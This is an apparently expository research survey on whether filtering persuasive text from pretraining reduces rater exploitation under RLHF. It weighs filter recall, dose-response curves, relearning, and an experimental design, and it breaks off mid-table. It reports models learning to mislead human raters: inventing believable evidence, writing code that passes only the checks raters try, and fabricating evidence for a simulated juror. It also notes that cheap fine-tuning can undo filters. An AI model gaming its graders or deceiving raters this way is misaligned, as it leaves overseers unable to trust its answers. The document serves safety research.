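Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, simulated a filter whose recall they knew exactly. They had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish and treated the Spanish as target text. The two versions totaled 1.2 billion tokens, about 60% of them Spanish. The team then trained 64-million-parameter models on the English plus a chosen share of the Spanish, as if the filter had missed that share.

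They measured how badly each model predicted the next token (its loss) in Spanish stories it hadn't seen. A high loss means the filter worked. The loss dropped quickly once the filter missed even a little Spanish. This is partly because the unfiltered data contained so much Spanish that a filter with 99% recall would still have let through about 7 million tokens of it.

Shilov and colleagues also trained models on all the English plus different amounts of Spanish, and recorded the loss for each amount. The resulting dose-response curve converts any model's loss into the number of Spanish tokens that would normally produce it. They used the curve to judge an alternative to filtering, in which the target text mostly changes a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes. One model trained this way received 144 million Spanish tokens that were not labelled as Spanish, but its loss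 matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. With a plain filter, all 144 million would have had their full effect.

The first sales letters that a filter misses would probably teach a model less about persuasion than the first Spanish stories teach it about Spanish. English stories teach a model almost no Spanish, but novels, news and forum threads already teach it a good deal about how people react to flattery or fear. For the same reason, removing every sales letter would probably achieve less than removing every Spanish story.

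A second experiment tested a subject that overlaps with related ones. The team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The filtered model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science, in case they contained biology, only lowered this to 4%. It harmed the model's knowledge of those three subjects much more, lowering the equivalent share from 93% to 33%. These models therefore seem to have learned little from the biology left in related articles, although Shilov and colleagues warn that much larger models might learn from very few examples.

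### From a loss to an equivalent residual

The same method could check a persuasion audit. In the earlier example, the filter caught 300 million tokens of target text and missed 92 million. Suppose a researcher trains small models on known amounts of target text, drawn at random from all 392 million tokens, and tests them on persuasive passages left out of training. The losses in this example are invented.

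| Target tokens in training | Loss on persuasive passages |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 3.30 |
| 100 million | 3.20 |
| 392 million (no filter) | 3.10 |

If the model trained on the filtered corpus has a loss of 3.25, halfway between the first two rows, its equivalent residual is about 65 million tokens. This means the 92 million missed tokens taught it as much as 65 million typical ones would have. Weighted recall, which weights each text by how much it teaches the model, is then 1 − 65/392, or 83%, compared with 77% when every token counts equally. If the loss is 3.15 instead, the equivalent residual is 246 million tokens and weighted recall is 37%, which would mean the filter caught the crude advertisements but missed the text that taught the model most.

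The starting amount is harder to establish for persuasion than it was for Spanish, because researchers can assemble English stories with no Spanish in them, but every large English corpus contains some persuasion. They can get a rough idea of how much is already there by adding more and measuring the effect. Suppose that loss falls by the same amount whenever the total dose doubles, and that a researcher adds 100 million tokens of target text, then another 200 million. If the corpus already held the equivalent of 100 million, the total goes from 100 to 200 to 400 million, and both additions lower the loss equally. If it held only 10 million, the total goes from 10 to 110 to 310 million, and the second addition lowers the loss by only 43% as much as the first. This calculation depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which nobody seems to have measured for persuasion.

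Loss is also a crude measure of persuasion knowledge. A model trained on hotel advertisements gets better at predicting them partly because it learns terms like "breakfast" and "sea view".

### Random errors in medical labels

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested errors in both directions. Its target was medical knowledge, and its main filter removed single tokens from educational web pages. The filter's best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. The researchers made it worse by reversing a random share r of its decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones dropped out:

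error rate = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

Reversing 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. For each error rate, the researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters and worked out how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. They call this ratio the compute slowdown, and a bigger slowdown means a more effective filter. The first small increases in error reduced the slowdown sharply. Further errors mattered less because the filter had already lost most of its effect.

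Real filters' errors tend to cluster in certain genres, such as novels. Random errors leave a thin sample of the whole subject in the corpus, which may teach it efficiently, while clustered errors leave some parts of the subject unfiltered. A filter with clustered errors could therefore look better on average loss even though the model learns everything about swindling that novels contain. A persuasion experiment should simulate errors clustered by genre as well as random ones.

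The researchers also found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In tests with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping general knowledge as the models grew, though it lowered performance on everything somewhat. This remedy won't work for persuasion because persuasion is too common on the web.

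### Filtering tokens or documents

In the same study, removing single tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30.

The document filter removed 18% of documents, although only about half of the tokens in them were medical. It also missed the medical remarks scattered through the documents it kept. The difference between document and token filtering showed when the models were asked how adults get botulism. The document-filtered model cited contaminated food, though it named the wrong microbes, while one of the token-filtered models cited bullying, peer pressure and social media.

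How much the two kinds of filter differ depends on the test. On two medical exams, models trained with either filter scored close to chance. *DETER* compared how much medical text it takes to undo each filter in a model with about a billion parameters. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the document-filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of such papers, roughly the length of 75 average web documents. The token-filtered model needed 230,000, only about twice as many.

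Token filtering would be harder for persuasion than for medicine, because a persuasive sentence such as "Two rooms left at this price" can be made entirely of ordinary words, while "catheter" is a medical word wherever it appears. In the medical study, token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than ones trained on labels for single tokens, so a developer could try training a token filter on the passage labels from an audit. It is an open question whether such a filter could separate the pressure in a letter from the rest of the letter.

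### Do larger models need less missed text?

Most of the direct evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In the medical study, the slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter, across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and found a similar trend. They also cite a study that reports the trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

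These comparisons are between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, and the gap between them can widen even as the filtered model improves. This happened with viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations. A human rater interacts only with the filtered model, so how persuasive it is matters more than how persuasive it would have been without the filter.

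Other evidence suggests that a given amount of missed text does more harm in a larger model. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, which means deliberately planting harmful training documents. In that research, the number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters. This is plausible but uncertain, because attackers design poisoned documents to teach one particular response, while the text a filter misses is varied and was not written to train a model.

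The evidence conflicts on whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. In *DETER*, the medical text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, as models grew from 113 million parameters to about a billion, although the larger ones had trained on roughly nine times as much text. For the protein models, the computing time needed rose with size, even as a share of the original training, but it still cost only about $80 for the largest.

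*Shaping capabilities* suggests that both trends could be real. Filtering might become more effective as models grow, then less effective once they can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. The paper calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The scaling experiments so far stop at 5 billion, so they provide little evidence about the leading models.

### Knowledge and tendencies

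Medicine and virology consist largely of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suppresses precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, much better than it suppresses propensities. These are general tendencies, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. They require no precise information, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text.

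They proposed this to explain why their biology filter worked while filters for toxic text had a poorer record. Two teams had trained models on text with toxic and other harmful content filtered out, then given the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. Both teams guessed that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models further and found that filtering didn't consistently protect them against harmful fine-tuning. A few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could also make them behave badly.

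In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) got much better results by combining filtering with other methods. They rewrote unsafe pages as safer ones, added text explaining why a model should refuse some requests, and tagged harmful text during training so that they could steer the model away from it later. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this drop reflects all the methods together, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

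*Shaping capabilities* offers an explanation for the difference between medicine and toxicity. A model that has seen almost no medical text can recognise a medical question as unfamiliar. After training to refuse medical questions, one token-filtered model refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model while still answering ordinary questions. Toxic text uses words the model has often seen in harmless contexts, so it doesn't look unfamiliar. Manipulative text also uses such words, which could make a filtered model harder to train against manipulation.

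Persuasion includes both knowledge and tendencies. A filter could remove most of the pages that state a fact such as that an expensive first offer makes the next one seem cheap. But a model could still learn the tendency to sound more confident than the evidence allows from reviews, speeches and forum arguments. To exploit a rater, a model probably needs tendencies more than knowledge. Persuasion also doesn't meet O'Brien and colleagues' condition that the knowledge come from a small share of documents.

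*Alignment Pretraining* showed that pretraining text can affect tendencies too, so the distinction isn't absolute. But it is easier to add a concentrated set of documents than to remove one that is scattered through the training data.

Tendencies may also respond more gradually to labelling errors. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studied methods for keeping unwanted traits, including sycophancy, out of a model during fine-tuning. When the researchers put the unwanted trait into 5% of about 1,250 supposedly clean examples, its leakage into the model's behaviour rose from 22% to 30%. Leakage reached 44% when a quarter of the examples contained the trait, and 59% when half did. False alarms made comparatively little difference. If pretraining worked the same way, a persuasion filter with moderate recall would still have some effect. However, results from a few thousand fine-tuning examples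 are weak evidence about a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

A filter with perfect recall might still leave a model able to do what the filter was meant to prevent. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were intended to produce unsafe images, and used a classifier called LlavaGuard to judge the results.

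| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% labelled unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% labelled unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% labelled unsafe | 20.6% |
| None labelled unsafe | 16.6% |
| None labelled unsafe by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images instead of synthetic ones, none labelled unsafe | 23.1% |

The curve is steepest at low doses, as it was for Spanish, but it starts well above zero. Friedrich and colleagues argue that missed images can't explain this. The strictest filter discarded 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, yet unsafe outputs fell by only 3 points. In the collection filtered only by LlavaGuard, just 1.0% of images were flagged as unsafe by at least two of the other three classifiers. Switching to real web images made the problem worse, so it wasn't specific to synthetic images.

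The 1.0% figure is less decisive than it looks, because small doses had large effects in the same experiment. Going from none to 1.2% added 4 points, so an undetected 1% could plausibly add 3 or 4. But that is about as much as the strictest filter removed, and it leaves the other 13.6% unexplained. The same classifier judged the training images and the outputs, so any kind of picture it couldn't recognise as unsafe would mostly have gone uncounted in both.

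Friedrich and colleagues think the remainder comes mainly from the generator's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. A persuasion-filtered model could do something similar, because it would still learn that people love their grandchildren, fear debt and trust doctors, and training could teach it to use those facts. In the image study, nudity and sexual content closely followed their share in the training data, while hate and self-harm, which depend more on context, showed no significant relation to it. Manipulation also depends heavily on context, so this result gives little reason to expect that filtering would work well for it.

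With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of how much harmful text was in the training data, so the filter only affected what people could get from the model when they tried to elicit unsafe outputs. Feedback training falls between ordinary prompting and deliberate elicitation, because raters don't ask for manipulation but may reward it.

This study also helps show whether an audit should emphasise the residual or the elusion rate. When the same 96,000 unsafe images were part of a collection of 8 million, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% for a collection of 1 million. Doubling the training time at a fixed share of 0.6% doubled the model's exposure to unsafe images but hardly changed the result. Tripling the size of the image generator also made little difference. If text works the same way, the elusion rate predicts behaviour better than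 the residual. The poisoning research suggests the opposite, so an audit should report both.

### How persuasion can return after filtering

Later stages of training can restore what a filter removed. In the image study, Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. In the model trained on no images labelled unsafe, the share of unsafe outputs then rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the generator more capable and realistic in general. Training a persuasion-filtered model on fluent, helpful answers could have a similar effect, even if none of the answers were manipulative.

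Fine-tuning on persuasive text is a more direct route. The two studies described in the first section both used arguments that Anthropic had published for research. *Emergent Persuasion* excluded every deceptive argument, leaving 1,014 arguments on 56 harmless claims. Even at 400 tokens each, these arguments would total about 400,000 tokens, less than half a percent of the 92 million that the filter missed in the worked example. The fine-tuned model attempted persuasion more often. It also argued for a few plainly harmful claims, which it had never done before fine-tuning. Training took at most four hours on one graphics processor.

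*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that training on these arguments made a model more persuasive. Texts from GPT-4, which had no such training, changed people's views no more than neutral texts did. The paper also cites an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in which later training and prompting increased persuasiveness far more than model size did.

A filtered model would have less existing knowledge for fine-tuning to revive, so it might need more examples to reach the same level, but nobody seems to have tested this. The medical and protein experiments suggest the number of extra examples could be small, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models resisted retraining for much longer.

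*DETER* describes a way to slow relearning by regularly training the model to predict a sample of the removed documents badly, in addition to filtering. At about a billion parameters, the added training raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the filter from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, but it also somewhat hurt the model's knowledge of biology. Doing the same with persuasion could do much more damage, because persuasive text shares most of its language with everything else people write.

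Filtering only the later stages wouldn't be enough either. In *Shaping capabilities*, starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A developer would have to filter persuasion from the start of pretraining and then check the example conversations, model answers and preference data used afterwards.

A model gets some information only when people use it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biology information when it appeared in the prompt. During feedback training, the prompt may describe the rater. For example, a user who writes "I know nothing about tax, so please be thorough" tells the model that a long answer will impress them and that they may not notice mistakes.

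## How do precision and recall limit what an experiment on rater exploitation can show?

To test whether filtering reduces rater exploitation, a researcher would train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, give both the same feedback training, and count how often people accept each model's wrong answers. If the two rates were the same, persuasion text might not matter, or the filter might have missed enough of it to teach the model anyway. If the rates differed, the cause could be losing the persuasion text or losing the harmless documents the filter removed with it.

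### The human false positive rate

The best-known measurement of rater exploitation comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. During training, automatic graders replaced the human raters. For the questions, the team tried one grader trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The grader for programs rewarded those that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

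Real people then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The human false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

| Task and grader | Rate before training | Rate after training | Change in approval of all answers |
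|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised grader | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general grader | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The question-answering model learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the ones raters thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, raters mistook wrong answers for correct ones much less often.

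They calculated the rate only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Otherwise, a model that had learned to answer the easy questions would get only the harder ones wrong. Raters make more mistakes on those, so the model would look more manipulative than before. Their sampling plan implies that each rate comes from about 100 wrong answers, so the 24-point rise in the first row has a margin of error of about 13 points.

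### What later work found

The study has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The graders never received the passage. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly and could only reward it for sounding right.

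With the full passages restored and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general grader, and the model no longer raised its reward while becoming less accurate. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that such cuts are common in practice and that they withheld the passage because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

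The second argument has some merit because raters often judge answers they can't verify, but most raters can verify something. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and nobody else seems to have repeated it with the corrected setup. The 18- to 24-point rises are therefore a poor guide to how much exploitation ordinary feedback training produces, although the measure is still good.

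Other studies support the general claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that feedback training made evaluators more satisfied but increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded small models for persuading a simulated juror to convict defendants from old London trials. With a stubborn juror, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six after 100 training steps. The juror was another language model, so this doesn't show that people would have believed the invented evidence.

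However, people do accept many false claims from chatbots. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants persuaded participants who weren't told which answers were right 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 48% of the time when arguing for false ones. An experiment on filtering should measure both rates. If filtering lowered them equally, it would have made the model less convincing in general without making its raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

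### How missed text hides an effect

Let D be the number of percentage points by which removing all the target text would lower the human false positive rate after feedback training. An experiment can't measure D directly, because every filter leaves some target text behind. If the filter's weighted recall is r, the model still receives a share 1 − r of the original dose. Let g(x) be the share of the full effect that a share x of the text produces, so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Then:

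observed effect = D × (1 − g(1 − r))

If the response is linear, g(x) = x and the observed effect is rD. Dividing it by r gives D.

If a model learns the most from the first texts, the texts the filter misses have more than their share of the effect. The observed effect is then at most rD, so dividing it by r gives a lower bound on D. There is no upper bound without further assumptions, because the model could learn almost everything from the first few texts, and then even a large D would produce an observed effect near zero.

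If a model learns more from later texts than from the first ones, the inequality reverses and dividing by r gives an upper bound. This could happen if the model needed many examples before it could use a technique at all.

The table shows the results an experiment would give if D were 10 points. The saturating curve is d/(d + 0.05), scaled so that it equals 1 at the full dose. On this curve, the first 4.5% of the target text produces half the effect. The accelerating curve is d².

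| Weighted recall | Linear response | Saturating response | Accelerating response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 76% | 7.6 points | 1.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 90% | 9.0 points | 3.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% | 9.5 points | 4.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 8.3 points | 10.0 points |

At the worked example's recall of 76%, the same filter on the same corpus could produce an effect of 7.6 points or 1.3 points, depending on the shape of the dose-response curve. Nobody has measured this curve for persuasion, but the curves for Spanish and unsafe images were steepest at low doses, so the saturating column could realistically apply to persuasion too.

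Uncertainty about r matters much less than uncertainty about the curve. If an audit put weighted recall between 67% and 83%, an observed effect of 7.6 points would imply a D between 9.2 and 11.3 under the linear response. A more precise audit would narrow that range but wouldn't help the researcher choose between the columns.

### How many ratings a smaller effect needs

The number of ratings needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so an effect half as large needs four times as many ratings. In the example, the experiment would need (10/7.6)², or about 1.7, times as many ratings as it would with a perfect filter if the response is linear, and about 58 times as many with the saturating response.

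Suppose raters accept 65% of the unfiltered model's wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points, to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 370 ratings of wrong answers from each model. Detecting a fall of 7.6 points takes about 650 ratings per model, and a fall of 1.3 points takes about 22,000. At three minutes each, 22,000 ratings would take 1,100 hours. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 per question, so the ratings would cost $33,000 to $66,000 per model.

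With only 100 wrong answers per model, as in their study, a fall of 10 points would have about a 30% chance of reaching significance. An experiment of that size could easily miss the effect of a filter that undid two fifths of the rise they found.

These figures compare the models only after feedback training. A filtered model might already be less convincing before that training, so to find out whether it also learns less exploitation, the researcher has to compare how much each model's rate rises during training. That requires measuring four rates instead of two. Each rate also needs about twice as many ratings, because a difference between two rises varies more than a difference between two rates, so the total number of ratings roughly quadruples.

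Restricting the comparison to questions that every model got wrong leaves few questions when there are many models. If eight models each got half of the questions wrong independently, all eight would be wrong on only one question in 256. It is better to compare the models two at a time, or to estimate how misleading each question is and adjust for that.

### Why more ratings cannot replace more pretraining runs

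Two models trained with the same recipe on the same corpus will differ somewhat, because their initial weights and the order of their training documents are random. If a researcher compares only one filtered model with one unfiltered model, collecting more ratings can't show whether a difference between them comes from the filter or from chance.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of variation for small game-playing programs. Leaving out the part that comes from the choice of test questions, the variance of a condition's average is:

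variance = (run variance) / R + (rating variance) / (R × N)

R is the number of training runs and N is the number of ratings per run. A larger N shrinks only the second term.

If the false positive rates of runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, one run with 370 ratings gives a standard error of about 3.9 points for the condition's average. Collecting ten times as many ratings from that run reduces the standard error only to 3.1 points, while adding two more runs with 370 ratings each reduces it to 2.3. The next table shows how many runs each condition would need even with unlimited ratings.

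| Effect to detect | Ratings per model if runs were identical | Runs per condition with unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 370 | 2 |
| 7.6 points | 650 | 3 |
| 1.3 points | 22,000 | 83 |

The small numbers in the last column are too low, because the researcher must also estimate the spread between runs from those same few runs. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common type of AI chip. At that rate, two conditions with 83 runs each would take 3.3 million hours. The researchers had enough compute for only one run per condition, and their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, not between runs.

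The figure of 3 points is invented, because nobody seems to have measured how much the human false positive rate varies between runs. Evidence on how much other measures vary is mixed. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web data, with five pretraining runs of a 400-million-parameter model for each. The difference in benchmark scores was about three times the standard deviation between runs, so a single pair of runs would usually have shown which method scored higher. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

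Feedback training may add more variation than pretraining does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one setting, four of six runs ended with a model that said "I don't know" to every question. Repeating feedback training takes little compute, so a researcher can run it five times from each pretrained model and average the results. This removes much of the variation from feedback training but none from pretraining.

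Pairing filtered and unfiltered models may also help. If both models in a pair start from the same random seed and see their shared documents in a similar order, some of the chance variation may cancel out. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes how to calculate confidence intervals for paired and unpaired designs by resampling training runs and test questions together.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for biased raters. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out the least consistent raters moved average harm ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had been inconsistent at random, the average would have stayed about the same. The experiment should therefore use the same pool of raters for every model and assign them at random.

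### What the false alarms do

So far we have assumed that the filter removes only target text. With a precision of 60%, two fifths of the documents it removes are something else. In the worked example, these 200,000 false alarms make up only 2.1% of the harmless text, so losing them would hardly affect the model's general ability. But they aren't spread evenly across the harmless text. If the corpus holds 50,000 warnings about manipulation, for example, the filter might remove 30,000 of them.

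Losing the warnings could increase exploitation because later training would have less to build on, which would hide some of the filter's benefit. Losing general social knowledge, such as how people react to a confident stranger, could reduce exploitation, which would make persuasion text look more important than it is.

Losing either the warnings or the social knowledge invalidates the bounds. Suppose that the response is linear, recall is 0.76, and removing all the target text would lower the false positive rate by 10 points, which is the true D. Removing only the caught target text then lowers the rate by 7.6 points. If losing the warnings raises the rate by 3 points, the observed drop is 4.6 points, and dividing by recall gives an estimate of 6.1 for D. If losing the social knowledge instead lowers the rate by a further 3 points, the observed drop is 10.6 points and the estimate is 13.9.

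*Alignment Pretraining* shows that even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made a model choose harmful actions more often at first, but after later training it chose them less often than the model trained without those documents. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. If persuasion text works the same way, D could be negative, and a perfect filter would make exploitation worse.

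The filter in that study reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31% before later training. It removed most text about AI, whether the AI behaved well or badly, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from removing the examples of bad behavior.

### Decoy removal

A decoy removal condition measures the effect of false alarms alone. The researcher leaves all the target text in the corpus, removes harmless documents like those the filter wrongly flagged, and trains a model on the rest.

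The simplest decoys are the filter's false alarms. If a filter flags 5% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, and those documents are of average length, it flags about 25 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, a strong language model could sort these into target text and false alarms for $25,000. The model would make mistakes, but the comparison could still be useful. If a tenth of the 200,000 decoys in the worked example were really target text, removing the decoys would take out 5% of the target text. This would lower the false positive rate by about 0.5 points if the response is linear and by almost nothing if it saturates.

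Subtracting the decoy effect from the filter's effect leaves the effect of the target text only if losing the false alarms matters equally whether or not the target text is there. That assumption could easily be wrong, because warnings about manipulation may have most of their effect on a model that has learned how to manipulate.

A fourth model can test the assumption. Its training data excludes the target text that the filter caught but keeps the text that the filter flagged by mistake. The table gives invented false positive rates.

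| | False alarms kept | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Caught target text kept | 65.0% (unfiltered) | 68.0% (decoy removal) |
| Caught target text removed | 57.4% | 60.4% (ordinary filter) |

Removing the false alarms raises the rate by 3 points in both rows, and removing the target text lowers it by 7.6 points in both columns, so the assumption holds. If the last cell were 57.4% instead, the warnings would affect only a model that had seen the target text. The subtraction would then give 10.6 points instead of 7.6, and a researcher without the fourth model could not detect the mistake.

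### A design that could give an answer

An adequate experiment would include at least these conditions:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No filter | Whether feedback training produces exploitation at all |
| The filter at three thresholds | How the effect changes as recall rises |
| Decoy removal | The effect of the false alarms |
| The strictest filter, with 5% or 25% of the removed target text put back | The response to known doses |

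Comparing the effect at the three thresholds helps to distinguish a linear response from a saturating one. If recall were 76%, 90% and 95%, the effect would grow by a quarter from the first threshold to the last under the linear response, but would more than triple under the saturating one. The strictest threshold also produces the most false alarms, so the decoys should match that threshold.

With known doses, the researcher doesn't need to estimate how much text was added. The decoy model is the last in the series because its corpus is what results from putting back all the target text that the strictest filter removed, leaving out only the false alarms. But text that the filter caught may be cruder than text it missed, so a further condition could use misses that the audit found.

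All the corpora should be the same size. Chen and colleagues filtered a larger pool until enough documents were left, while *Alignment Pretraining* repeated some of the documents it had kept. Filtering a larger pool is better if the pool is large enough, because repeating documents adds another difference between the conditions.

With three runs for each of the seven conditions, the experiment would take about 420,000 chip hours at the scale of *Alignment Pretraining*. Much smaller models would need less compute, but they might not argue well enough to fool anyone. The two dose conditions could share most of their training with the strictly filtered model and receive the extra text only in the last tenth of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, text added that late had most of the effect of text added throughout. Sharing that training would save about a quarter of the chip hours, though the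 filters would still have to run from the start.

Every model then needs identical feedback training, with the same prompts, grader, number of steps and example answers. Wen and colleagues' examples were 531 answers and arguments from research on debate, which they trained their question-answering model to imitate before feedback training. Such examples would teach persuasion to a model that had seen no persuasion text in pretraining. In *Emergent Persuasion*, about twice as many arguments were enough to change a model's behaviour. Answers without arguments would be safer examples.

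The feedback task should let the model and the grader read whatever they need to judge an answer, but leave the grader about as fallible as a hurried person, because a grader that never makes mistakes can't be exploited. The researcher should confirm that the unfiltered model's false positive rate rises during feedback training before running the other six conditions.

Finally, the researcher must check that filtering reduced the model's knowledge of persuasion. The researcher can measure each model's loss on persuasive passages, ask it to explain persuasion techniques, and have it argue assigned positions to people. These tests should be run before and after feedback training, in case that training restores what the filter removed.

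### Reading a positive result

If the filtered models mislead raters less often than the decoy models, by more than the variation between runs can explain, then persuasion text contributes to exploitation, whatever the filter's recall. When recall is low, removing all the persuasion text would probably have a larger effect than the one measured, because the filter left much of it in. For example, an effect of 4 points at a recall of 50% implies that removing all of it would have an effect, D, of at least 8 points, unless models learn more from later persuasion texts than from the first ones.

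A positive result is weaker without a decoy condition, because the filter may have worked by making the model worse at conversation in general. In that case, a developer could get the same result by removing almost any text about people.

The researcher should also check why the rate fell. A filtered model might flatter less and invent less evidence, as the hypothesis predicts, or it might write clumsier arguments for its wrong answers. Clumsier arguments would make its mistakes easier to spot, but that benefit might not last as models improve.

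### Reading a null result

If the experiment finds no difference, the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. The table shows the largest D compatible with a 95% interval for the filter's effect that reaches up to 2 points.

| Weighted recall | Linear response | Saturating response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 points | 44 points |
| 76% | 2.6 points | 15 points |
| 95% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
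| 99% | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

A null result at 99% recall would rule out any large effect under either curve, but at 76% recall it would still allow persuasion text to account for most of the 24-point rise that Wen and colleagues reported. An even steeper curve would allow a larger effect. A null result from a filter with low or unknown recall is therefore almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

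The other conditions can show which explanation is right. If persuasion knowledge didn't fall, the filter failed and the experiment didn't test the hypothesis. If the decoy models mislead raters more than the unfiltered ones do, the false alarms may have cancelled a real benefit. If the filtered models know much less about persuasion than the unfiltered ones but exploit raters just as much, that is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for the target text as the researcher defined it. The remaining knowledge could come from ordinary novels and conversations that no acceptable definition would cover.

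The most convincing null result comes from adding known amounts of the removed text back to strictly filtered training data. If the model exploits raters just as often with 5%, 25% or all of that text restored as it does without it, the text makes little difference. The target text that the strictest filter missed might still have been enough to produce the full effect by itself, so high recall matters here too.

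### Exploitation without prior knowledge

Feedback training might also teach a model that knows very little about persuasion to exploit raters. Yue and Vance carried out 814 training runs to find out what a model learns from its grader. When a grader accepted individual wrong answers, the model memorised them and hardly applied the mistake to new questions. But a grader's preference for a certain form of answer carried over easily. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions.

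Grading errors on some questions in a category also affect the model's answers to others in that category. In one experiment, twelve of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and the model knew all twelve answers. The model refused to name 31% of other such capitals when the grader accepted all twelve correct answers, and 85% when it rejected four of them. If raters are careless about one kind of question, a model may need very few examples to learn to treat that kind differently.

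Neither lesson requires knowledge of human psychology. Wei and colleagues found that as their models invented more evidence, the models also became worse at recognising it as false, so some of the misleading behaviour was probably not deliberate persuasion.

Reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives, as Yue and Vance point out, so the initial share of rewarded answers matters, but it matters less as training goes on. In a simple model of feedback training, the odds of a rewarded behaviour grow by the same factor with each equal amount of training. Suppose filtering cuts the initial share of exploitative answers from 10% to 1%.

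| Share of exploitative answers | At the start | After the odds grow tenfold | After the odds grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 10% | 53% | 99% |
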